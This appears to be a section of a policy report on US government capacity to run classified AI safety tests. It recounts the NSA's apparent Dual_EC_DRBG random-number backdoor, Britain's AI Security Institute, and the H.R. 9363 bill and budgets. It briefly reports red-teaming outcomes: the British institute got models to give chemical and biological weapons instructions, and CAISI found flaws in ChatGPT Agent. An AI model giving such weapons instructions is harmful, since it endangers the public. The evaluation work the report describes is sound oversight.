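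These centers have already worked on AI and cybersecurity for the agencies the order put in charge. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers and gain nothing if a particular model passes. Cleared federal officials would still make the final decision. Liu compares this with FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors check security and federal officials decide whether to authorize the service.

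Liu concedes that another step would take time and money, which is a serious problem with a 30-day window. If an assessor spent two weeks on each model, the government would have about two weeks left for everything else. The assessors could avoid most of the delay by checking the benchmark itself before any company submits a model, and again when the NSA changes it. They could ask whether the tasks resemble the attacks that matter and whether the threshold is sensible. This fits Liu's description of them as assessors of "evaluation standards."

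The centers would be more independent of AI companies than of the NSA. All four have Defense Department sponsors, and the NSA sponsors the Center for Communications and Computing. A center that depends on an agency's funding may hesitate to tell that agency its test is bad. It could still catch honest errors, which are probably more common than deliberate ones, but Congress or an inspector general would be better placed to detect a conflict of interest.

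The Federation proposes a different job for NIST, which would consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners that get early access to covered models. The order contains no such criteria, so a hospital network or a regional bank can't know how to qualify. NIST could write the criteria without seeing the secret threshold or any model's score, and it already writes security standards that such organizations use.

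## An earlier case: NIST's reliance on the NSA for cryptography

NIST depended on the NSA's secret expertise long before either agency tested AI models. NIST writes the encryption standards that civilian agencies must follow and that companies around the world adopt, while the NSA employs more cryptographers than anyone else. In 2006 NIST standardized a method from the NSA for generating random numbers. The method probably let the NSA predict those numbers and so read messages whose encryption relied on them.

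Much of the public evidence on how this happened comes from the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). The committee's outside members advise NIST's director. Seven experts examined the case on the committee's behalf and wrote separate reports, which sometimes disagree.

### The duty to consult the NSA

Congress requires NIST to consult other agencies, including the NSA, when it develops security standards for federal computer systems that are not national-security systems. According to the U.S. Code's *Computer standards program*, the consultation is meant to improve security, avoid duplicated work and keep these standards compatible with those for national-security systems. The law does not give the NSA a vote, and it requires NIST to let the public comment.

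A 1989 agreement between the agencies came close to giving the NSA a veto over NIST's security techniques. A working group with equal numbers from each agency reviewed the techniques before the public saw them. If the agencies could not settle a dispute within 60 days, either could take it to the secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and NIST could not go ahead until the dispute was resolved. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and one of the seven experts, wrote that such a veto would have been inappropriate and possibly illegal. He thought the wording of a 2010 revision was closer to what Congress intended.

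The NSA's advice was valuable but hard to trust, because the agency both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones. In the 1970s it influenced the Data Encryption Standard, NIST's first encryption standard. The agency's unexplained changes to the cipher's internal tables protected against a type of attack that academic researchers discovered only years later. But the NSA also pushed for a shorter key, which made the cipher easier to break by trying every key. For years outsiders suspected that the changes to the tables were also meant to weaken the cipher.

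NIST had few people who could judge such advice. Ron Rivest of MIT, another of the experts, counted "just a handful of cryptographers" there in 2014, although the agency was responsible for more than 20 cryptographic standards and guidelines. While working on the 2006 standard, it had no staff with expertise in elliptic curves, the mathematics behind the NSA's method. Its cryptographers were short of time and concentrated on the parts of the standard they understood better.

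### How Dual_EC_DRBG works

Encryption depends on keys that nobody can guess, which computers make from random numbers. Because true randomness is slow to collect, a computer usually collects a little and feeds it to a program called a pseudorandom number generator, which produces a longer sequence of numbers. The program keeps a hidden number called its state. At each step it uses the state to calculate an output, which other people may see, and then a new state. Anyone who learned the state could run the same program and calculate all the later outputs and any keys made from them.

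The NSA's method, Dual_EC_DRBG, uses two fixed, public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. Roughly, it multiplies the state by Q to get the output and by P to get the next state. This kind of multiplication is easy to do but practically impossible to undo, so someone who sees the output can't work back to the state.

The weakness is that P and Q may have a hidden relationship. To illustrate with ordinary numbers, suppose Q is 5, P is 35 and the state is 4. The output is 4 × 5 = 20, and the next state is 4 × 35 = 140. Someone who knows that P is seven times Q can multiply the output by 7 and get 140, without learning that the state was 4. From then on, that person can calculate everything the generator produces.

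With ordinary numbers, anyone could find the 7 by dividing 35 by 5. On an elliptic curve that division is impractical, but whoever chooses the constants can multiply Q by a secret number to get P. The real generator also drops about 16 bits of each output. This adds little security, because an attacker can try all roughly 65,000 possible values for the missing bits and check each against the next output.

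### The warnings before 2013

The NSA supplied P and Q. It told NIST that it had generated them in a secure, classified way, according to Steven Lipner of Microsoft, also one of the seven. In October 2004 NIST staff asked the security company Cygnacom where the constants came from and learned that the NSA had said not to discuss it.

NIST based its standard on the work of X9, a financial industry standards committee that included both agencies. By 2005, members of X9 knew that whoever chose the constants could give themselves a trapdoor, a secret way to defeat the method. In 2006, researchers found another fault, a slight bias in the output. NIST could have fixed the bias by dropping more bits from the output, which would also have made the trapdoor impractical to use. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this.

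NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG that year as one of four approved methods. It allowed companies to generate their own constants but recommended the NSA's, and companies had to include the NSA's in any product for which they wanted government validation of the method. NIST knew of nobody who had asked to validate different constants.

The NSA argued that keeping its constants would protect existing investments, and the Defense Department was already using the method. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer and one of the experts, found the argument very weak. Two products can exchange encrypted messages even if they generate random numbers differently, so new constants would not have stopped them from communicating.

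In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson explained the possible trapdoor in a short talk at Crypto, a major cryptography conference. They showed that someone with the secret number could predict the generator's output, but not that anyone had the number. The security writer Bruce Schneier publicized the problem in *Wired* that November, and NIST replied that it had "no evidence" that anyone knew the secret numbers and no plans to withdraw the generator.

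NIST's staff later told the reviewers that they had asked themselves whether they thought there was a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether to approve a method that could have one.

### The 2013 disclosures and the withdrawal

In September 2013, news organizations reported on documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The documents described an NSA program to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and influence standards. According to Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014), the documents suggested that the NSA had sabotaged the algorithm Dual_EC_DRBG.

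Within days NIST advised people to stop using the method and reopened the standard for public comment. It removed the method from its draft guidance in April 2014 and from the final version in 2015. By then more than 50 validated products or components included the method, though many may never have used it. It was the default in some versions of a widely used software library from the company RSA. Rivest thought the harm to users might be small but the damage to NIST's credibility was considerable.

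The experts disagreed about how likely sabotage was. Felten considered an NSA trapdoor highly likely, and Rivest thought it almost certain. Lipner saw no clear sign in NIST's account that either agency had deliberately weakened the method. They could not settle the matter because the NSA had not yet cleared its messages with NIST for release and sent nobody to the experts' main meeting. Preneel concluded that NIST had been negligent, but that there was too little information to tell whether it had been complicit.

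### The 2014 review and the reforms

The Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology adopted its recommendations in July 2014. It accepted that NIST would keep seeking the NSA's advice, but said NIST "must be in a position to assess it and reject it when warranted." NIST could do this with its own staff or with help from outside cryptographers. The committee also urged NIST to hire more experts and to seek changes to any requirements to work with the NSA that limited its independence.

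Rivest suggested a team of about 40 cryptographers, or at least two for each standard. The committee's chairman doubted that NIST had the resources for its cybersecurity work and called the task "mission impossible," according to FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014).

Two of the experts' proposals dealt with secret knowledge. Lipner wanted NIST to publish an unclassified evaluation of every new standard. NIST could also use a classified evaluation by the NSA, but the published one had to reach consistent results. Rivest wanted NIST to ask the NSA which existing standards would be unacceptable if everyone knew what the NSA knew about them. If the NSA refused to answer, he wanted NIST to plan to replace every standard the NSA had helped develop, except those with a mathematical proof of security that outside experts accepted.

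In its response, NIST (2015) announced an extra $6 million for cryptographic and related security work, along with plans to hire experts and revise its agreement with the NSA. NIST did not report putting Rivest's question to the NSA.

NIST (2016) published the new rules a year later. They require NIST to credit the NSA for any significant contribution to a standard, even when the law prevents NIST from naming the NSA employees involved. If secret information materially affects a standard, NIST must make every effort to publish a meaningful summary. Biden's 2024 rule on sharing AI test results had no such requirement.

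The reforms made the relationship more open but did not end it. The two agencies' technical staff continued to meet every month, and Congress kept NIST's duty to consult the NSA, which Representative Alan Grayson had proposed to remove. However, NIST's rules state that it makes the final decision on a standard.

NIST also relied more on outsiders. It invited cryptographers around the world to submit encryption methods that could withstand future quantum computers, and to attack one another's submissions. The National Academies' *An Assessment of Selected Divisions* (2025) called the program a "jewel." Two of NIST's earlier competitions had already produced widely trusted standards, both designed by Europeans. NIST still needs expert staff to judge the entries and the attacks on them, and by 2025 about half of its cryptography group was working on quantum-resistant methods.

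### Cryptography staffing since 2025

NIST then lost many of its computer security staff. In 2025 Cybersecurity Dive reported that Matthew Scholl, chief of the division that includes the cryptography group, had left, along with two group leaders and roughly ten others. CyberScoop reported that by early 2026 the laboratory that contains the division had lost about 89 employees and had 289 left, a loss of roughly a quarter.

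It is unclear how many of them were cryptographers. Neither of the two group leaders ran the cryptography group. Andrew Regenscheid, who had briefed the experts in 2014, still led that group in June 2026, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Technology Group Staff*. That staff list includes associates as well as federal employees, so counting the names would not show whether NIST had hired the 40 cryptographers that Rivest recommended.

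The effect on a related program is clearer. NIST checks whether the encryption in commercial products meets its standards, and its last 30 checks took an average of 348 days. David Hawes, the program's manager, told an advisory board that the program had cut its backlog from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, but would have done much better without the recent losses.

In December 2026, the public again had to rely on the NSA to learn about a possible encryption problem. On December 2, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use. They saw no immediate, widespread threat. NIST (2026) issued its own statement a day later. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST's statement named no algorithms and gave no technical details, and that the NSA had been the most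 useful source of technical information.

NIST's silence is not evidence that it lacked the expertise to assess the discoveries, because, as Soghoian understood it, people who knew the details had promised to keep them secret. *NIST mulls more 'aggressive' timeline on PQC migration* (Johnson, 2026) reports that NIST did back its quantum-resistant standards and consider retiring older encryption sooner. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) had seen no evidence that AI had broken modern encryption. But without the technical details, outsiders could not check the discoveries as they had checked Dual_EC_DRBG.

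### What carries over to AI testing

The committee's main lesson applies to AI testing. If an NSA analyst tells NIST that a hacking task is unrealistic, or a weapons expert advises it to drop most of its chemistry questions, someone at NIST has to understand the reasons well enough to disagree. A security clearance is not enough, because a cleared employee who knew nothing about elliptic curves could have read the NSA's files on Dual_EC_DRBG and still missed the problem.

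NIST also needs the authority to reject advice. It had that authority with Dual_EC_DRBG, because it made the final decision on its own standards, and it has it with its unclassified AI tests. Under Executive Order 14409, however, NIST is only consulted on the classified hacking benchmark, so it lacks that authority there.

The greatest difference is that NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG, including its constants, so Shumow and Ferguson could find the possible trapdoor without a clearance or anyone's permission. Outsiders cannot examine the NSA's secret benchmark this way. Even with public scrutiny, NIST kept the method for six years after their 2007 talk and gave it up only after a leak.

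Felten pointed out that NIST could have generated new constants at random in a public ceremony, so that nobody would have to trust the NSA. NIST has no similar way to replace AI test questions whose value comes from secret knowledge of real attacks.

Lipner's proposal for a public evaluation alongside the classified one is easier to adapt to AI. NIST could test the same models as the NSA using public hacking tasks and, if the NSA shared its conclusions, ask for an explanation whenever they differed sharply from NIST's. The check would be weaker than in cryptography, where the public and classified evaluations examine the same method. The two agencies' hacking tests would use different tasks, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other even if neither agency had made a mistake.

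## Building the capacity in-house: Britain's institute and proposals in Congress

NIST accepted the NSA's random-number generator partly because nobody on its staff understood the mathematics behind it. An agency with its own experts depends less on its partners, and Britain has done more than the United States to build that expertise in-house. A bill in Congress would let NIST's office run classified tests itself, but with much less money than the British institute has.

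### Britain's institute

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside a civilian ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The new name reflected a focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, according to ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established*.

Britain's AI Security Institute says its funding is £66 million a year, and it has priority access to public supercomputers. Transformer calculated in July 2026 that the institute had almost six times the funding of NIST's CAISI and more than three times the staff. The institute has just over 100 technical staff, so CAISI probably had a few dozen people. The 34 posts NIST requested for CAISI for 2027 might therefore double its staff.

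DSIT (2026) included £240 million for Britain's institute in its research budget for the four years from April 2026. That averages £60 million a year, slightly less than its current funding, so the institute may not grow much. But its managers can plan four years ahead, while a third of CAISI's 2026 funding came from a loan that covered only 2025 and 2026.

DSIT reported that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. That figure isn't directly comparable with CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations, which may include several tests of the same model.

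The British findings are easier to trace than CAISI's, because OpenAI and Anthropic list some of them in their safety reports. Kanishka Narayan, a minister at DSIT, told Parliament in March 2026 that before releasing their models, companies had addressed many of the vulnerabilities the British institute found. CAISI may report more of its findings in private, though OpenAI publicly credited it with finding the flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

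### How much of its secret work Britain borrows

The institute has hired some of the kinds of experts that NIST has to borrow. Its staff include weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers, some of them from the intelligence agencies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute told the newspaper that it had got AI models to share instructions for making chemical and biological weapons. A former weapons inspector, unlike a computer scientist, can judge whether such instructions would work.

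Some of the AI Security Institute's leaders also have intelligence backgrounds. Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, joined the advisory board early on, when the institute had about 30 technical researchers. Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's former chief AI officer, became interim director in September 2025. He has since left the post, and Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were the directors by November 2026, when they wrote their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

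Recruits from intelligence agencies bring experience and contacts, but they can't bring their agencies' files, and their knowledge of current threats goes out of date after they leave. The institute therefore still needs partners, as NIST does. Since 2025 it has worked with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Defence Ministry's research organization, according to AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*. The laboratory's site at Porton Down is Britain's main center for defense against chemical and biological weapons.

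For hacking, the AI Security Institute's natural partner is the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ. The two have published joint work on how defenders can use advanced AI, but it is public advice, so it reveals little about any secret tests. Some of Britain's AI security research takes place outside the institute, in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership that includes universities and the intelligence agencies, according to The Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)*.

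The number of institute employees with clearances isn't public. Britain's two main clearance levels for secret work are Security Check, for regular access to secret material, and Developed Vetting, for top secret material. The institute's recruiters have tended to treat an existing clearance as an advantage, whereas NIST made one a condition for its specialist in offensive hacking. The British approach gives the institute more candidates to choose from, but some new employees can't start secret work immediately.

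No public evidence shows that the AI Security Institute writes its own classified test questions or runs models in its own accredited rooms. It withholds some of its methods as sensitive, but sensitive work isn't necessarily classified. Like NIST's office, it leaves nuclear weapons off its list of main research subjects. The institute probably borrows most of its secret threat information, but it has more people than NIST who can judge and use that information.

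The institute also has more to offer in return. British intelligence agencies, for example, got access to Mythos through it. It also has close ties to the prime minister's office. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, and in September 2026 became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

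### The White House asks to test first

The institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. It relies on their goodwill, and only new legislation could change that, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). Politico's sources were a senior administration official and another unnamed person (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026), but a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

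The senior official told Politico that the US wanted to secure its own systems before companies shared the models with partners, and said this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies." Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute and limited access to a set of US organizations. Stan does not report whether OpenAI also withheld a model.

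The security argument has some force. A model that finds flaws in widely used software is dangerous until someone fixes them, and every additional organization with access is another place it could leak from. But a British test does not have to delay an American one. The institute also finds weaknesses that companies fix before release, so excluding it removes a check that also protects American users.

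The administration soon reversed the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on reporting by the Telegraph, stated that American developers could again give the institute early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. It may have been longer, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before Politico's report.

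Even with more staff or secure rooms, the institute could not have tested Mythos 5.1 without access to it. NIST's office is less exposed to this problem because the leading developers are American, but it also relies on them to give access voluntarily. If the White House can ask companies to exclude British testers, it can also ask them to go to the NSA instead of NIST.

### What H.R. 9363 would permit

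In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte has sponsored the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, which would establish NIST's office in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The Commerce Department created the office on its own and can reorganize it the same way. The law would make the office harder for a later administration to abolish.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would let the center's director make voluntary agreements with developers for "classified or unclassified evaluations," which could cover hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The center could therefore run classified tests itself, which Commerce's 2025 instructions do not provide for. It could also test for nuclear dangers, which NIST had agreed to leave to the Energy Department.

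This permission would not give the center access to anyone's secrets. For example, the center could legally run a classified test of an AI model's nuclear knowledge, but it would need the Energy Department's help to write a good one.

The bill's main provisions on staff, money and organization are

- up to 15 technical experts whom Commerce could hire outside the normal civil-service rules, at up to the vice president's rate of pay
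- authorization of $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032
- an end date five years after the bill becomes law
- an optional study of moving the center elsewhere in Commerce or making it a separate agency within the department.

The limit of 15 is badly drafted because it applies to everyone hired "under this subsection," which also authorizes the hiring of ordinary staff. Read literally, it could restrict the center to 15 new employees in total, although Obernolte treated it as a limit on the specially hired experts.

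The optional study covers only moving the office within the Commerce Department. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have also discussed moving it to another department, such as Energy, which already has national-security resources.

The director would gain a place in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. Officials could still ignore the center's advice, but they would find it harder to leave the center out of the discussion.

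The center would also have to work with the Director of National Intelligence, CISA and others to write a definition of the AI systems it covers, and then publish it. H.R. 9363 does not connect this public definition to the NSA's secret threshold, so a model could meet one but not the other.

### What the bill leaves out

H.R. 9363 does not provide secure rooms, computers for classified work or faster security clearances. The center could pay for some of these from its general budget, but that would leave less money for testers.

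The bill also does not require other agencies to help. The director must consult Energy, Defense, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies, but they would not have to lend staff, answer questions or share their results. Biden's expired 30-day sharing rule was stronger on this point, even with its exceptions for secret information. The bill does not mention the TRAINS taskforce.

The bill's clause against unnecessary duplication covers only NIST's other work on AI. If the center and the NSA both wanted to run a classified hacking test on the same model, the bill would not settle which should do it or whether they had to compare results.

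The center's annual report to Congress could make the borrowing easier to follow. Commerce would have to describe the center's consultation with other agencies, identify staff shortages, and include any recommendations for filling them, including through temporary assignments from those agencies. The reports would go to one committee in each chamber, and the House Science Committee text does not require anyone to publish them.

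### The vote in committee

The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0 in the last week of June 2026 and reported it to the full House. Before the vote, members added to the bill work on standards for AI agents, research into explaining how models work, and assessments of AI that conducts AI research by itself.

Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to provide $100 million a year, but withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the limit on technical experts. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported more money and promised to work on the figure later. According to Transformer, a House procedural rule limited the bill to $20 million at this stage.

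A committee vote only makes the bill ready for the House to consider. If the House and Senate do not both pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### What the office costs

Even if the bill became law, Congress would still have to appropriate the $20 million it authorizes. That amount is also lower than the administration's request for 2027. NIST's formal budget request included $27 million for CAISI, while *NIST Budget Update*, a June presentation by Gates and Szakal (2026), gave the figure as $28 million.

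| Budget or proposal | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | About $15 million |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million |
| Institute for Progress, limited CAISI | $26 million |
| Administration's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million or $28 million |
| Institute for Progress, fully equipped CAISI | $84 million |
| British institute | £66 million, or roughly $90 million |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million |

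The administration wants CAISI to grow while the rest of NIST shrinks. Gates and Szakal show funding for NIST's laboratory programs, which include CAISI, falling about 14%, from $843.9 million in 2026 to $729.2 million in the 2027 request. The House's draft budget was slightly lower. NIST could move more money to CAISI from its other programs, but those programs would already be facing cuts.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) based its two estimates on the tasks that the AI Action Plan and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave CAISI. It consulted organizations that test AI and compared its staffing figures with those of similar bodies, including the British institute. With $26 million, CAISI could run basic tests of new American and foreign models and write initial standards. With $84 million, it could test more often, work closely with the intelligence agencies and carry out all its tasks.

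The higher estimate includes $24.6 million for developing tests and standards, $13.7 million for running tests and monitoring AI progress, $10.2 million for sharing findings and working with industry and other countries, and $3.5 million for bringing in AI expertise. Most of the remaining $32 million is for leadership, support staff, contracts and computing.

IFP assumes that a technical employee earns $195,200 and costs about $350,000 a year including benefits and overhead. At that rate, $52 million would pay for nearly 150 people. IFP sets computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overhead, which is less than $6 million a year in the $84 million version. Its published breakdown has no separate amount for secure rooms or classified computers.

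IFP also seems optimistic in expecting tests to last for many years before they need major updates, which would let CAISI move the tests' developers to other work. Many biology benchmarks can no longer distinguish between the best models, and CAISI replaced its 2024 hacking challenges with harder ones within two years. If tests become outdated this quickly, CAISI would have to keep paying people to write new ones.

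IFP expects even the larger CAISI to develop its chemical, biological and nuclear tests with other agencies, such as the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security. But it considers staff loans a stopgap, too "piecemeal" to sustain even the limited version. Temporary employees can meet an urgent need, but they take their knowledge with them when the loan ends. NIST also can't plan several years of testing around people whom another agency may recall.

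Other agencies could also pay CAISI for evaluations under the Economy Act, the reverse of NIST paying them for help. This would bring in money and might give CAISI a reason to see some classified requirements, but the paying agency would decide what to test.

### The case against building in-house

The first drawback of building in-house is that NIST would duplicate the secure computers, cleared staff and classified knowledge that the NSA and the Energy Department already have. It would pay for equipment that might stand idle between model releases, and it would compete with its partners for the same few experts. Hiring a weapons chemist from an Energy Department laboratory would help NIST but would not increase the number of weapons chemists in government.

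Some duplication is useful. NIST's experience with the NSA's random-number generator is a good reason to have a second group that can find the first group's mistakes. That group needs enough expertise and access to examine the work, but not its own copy of every laboratory and computer. With a partner's permission, a few cleared specialists at NIST could review the partner's test in its secure room.

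Clearances are another obstacle. A Top Secret investigation can take many months. If a university researcher joined NIST and waited nine months for a clearance, a developer that released a new model every three months would release three during the wait. Hiring only people who already have clearances avoids the delay but leaves few candidates. Many AI researchers in the United States are also foreign citizens, whom the government can rarely clear.

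Borrowing cleared people is therefore faster in an emergency, but it doesn't shorten the wait for NIST's own staff to get clearances. The delay is also a reason to start that process early. New employees can work on public tests while they wait, as long as NIST doesn't require a clearance before hiring them.

A more secret office could also lose some of the cooperation it now gets. If CAISI had used classified methods to attack ChatGPT Agent, it might have had to give OpenAI only a vague warning, and the company would have taken longer to fix the flaws. University scientists have less reason to help with tests whose results they can't see or publish, and companies may worry that an office so close to the intelligence agencies will use their models for spying.

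Britain's experience suggests that an office can do sensitive work without losing this cooperation. The institute works with security agencies but also publishes research and gives away Inspect, its software for testing models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. American companies have continued to give the institute models, apart from the interruption in September. However, this arrangement works partly because much of the institute's testing is public, and it might not survive a large shift toward classified work.

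Under H.R. 9363, the center could publish its evaluations but would not have to, and it would need a company's consent to disclose any information the company had supplied. Federal, state and local governments could not use that information to regulate the company's related activities. These protections might persuade a hesitant developer to hand over an unreleased model, but they could also leave outside scientists with too little information to check the center's conclusions.
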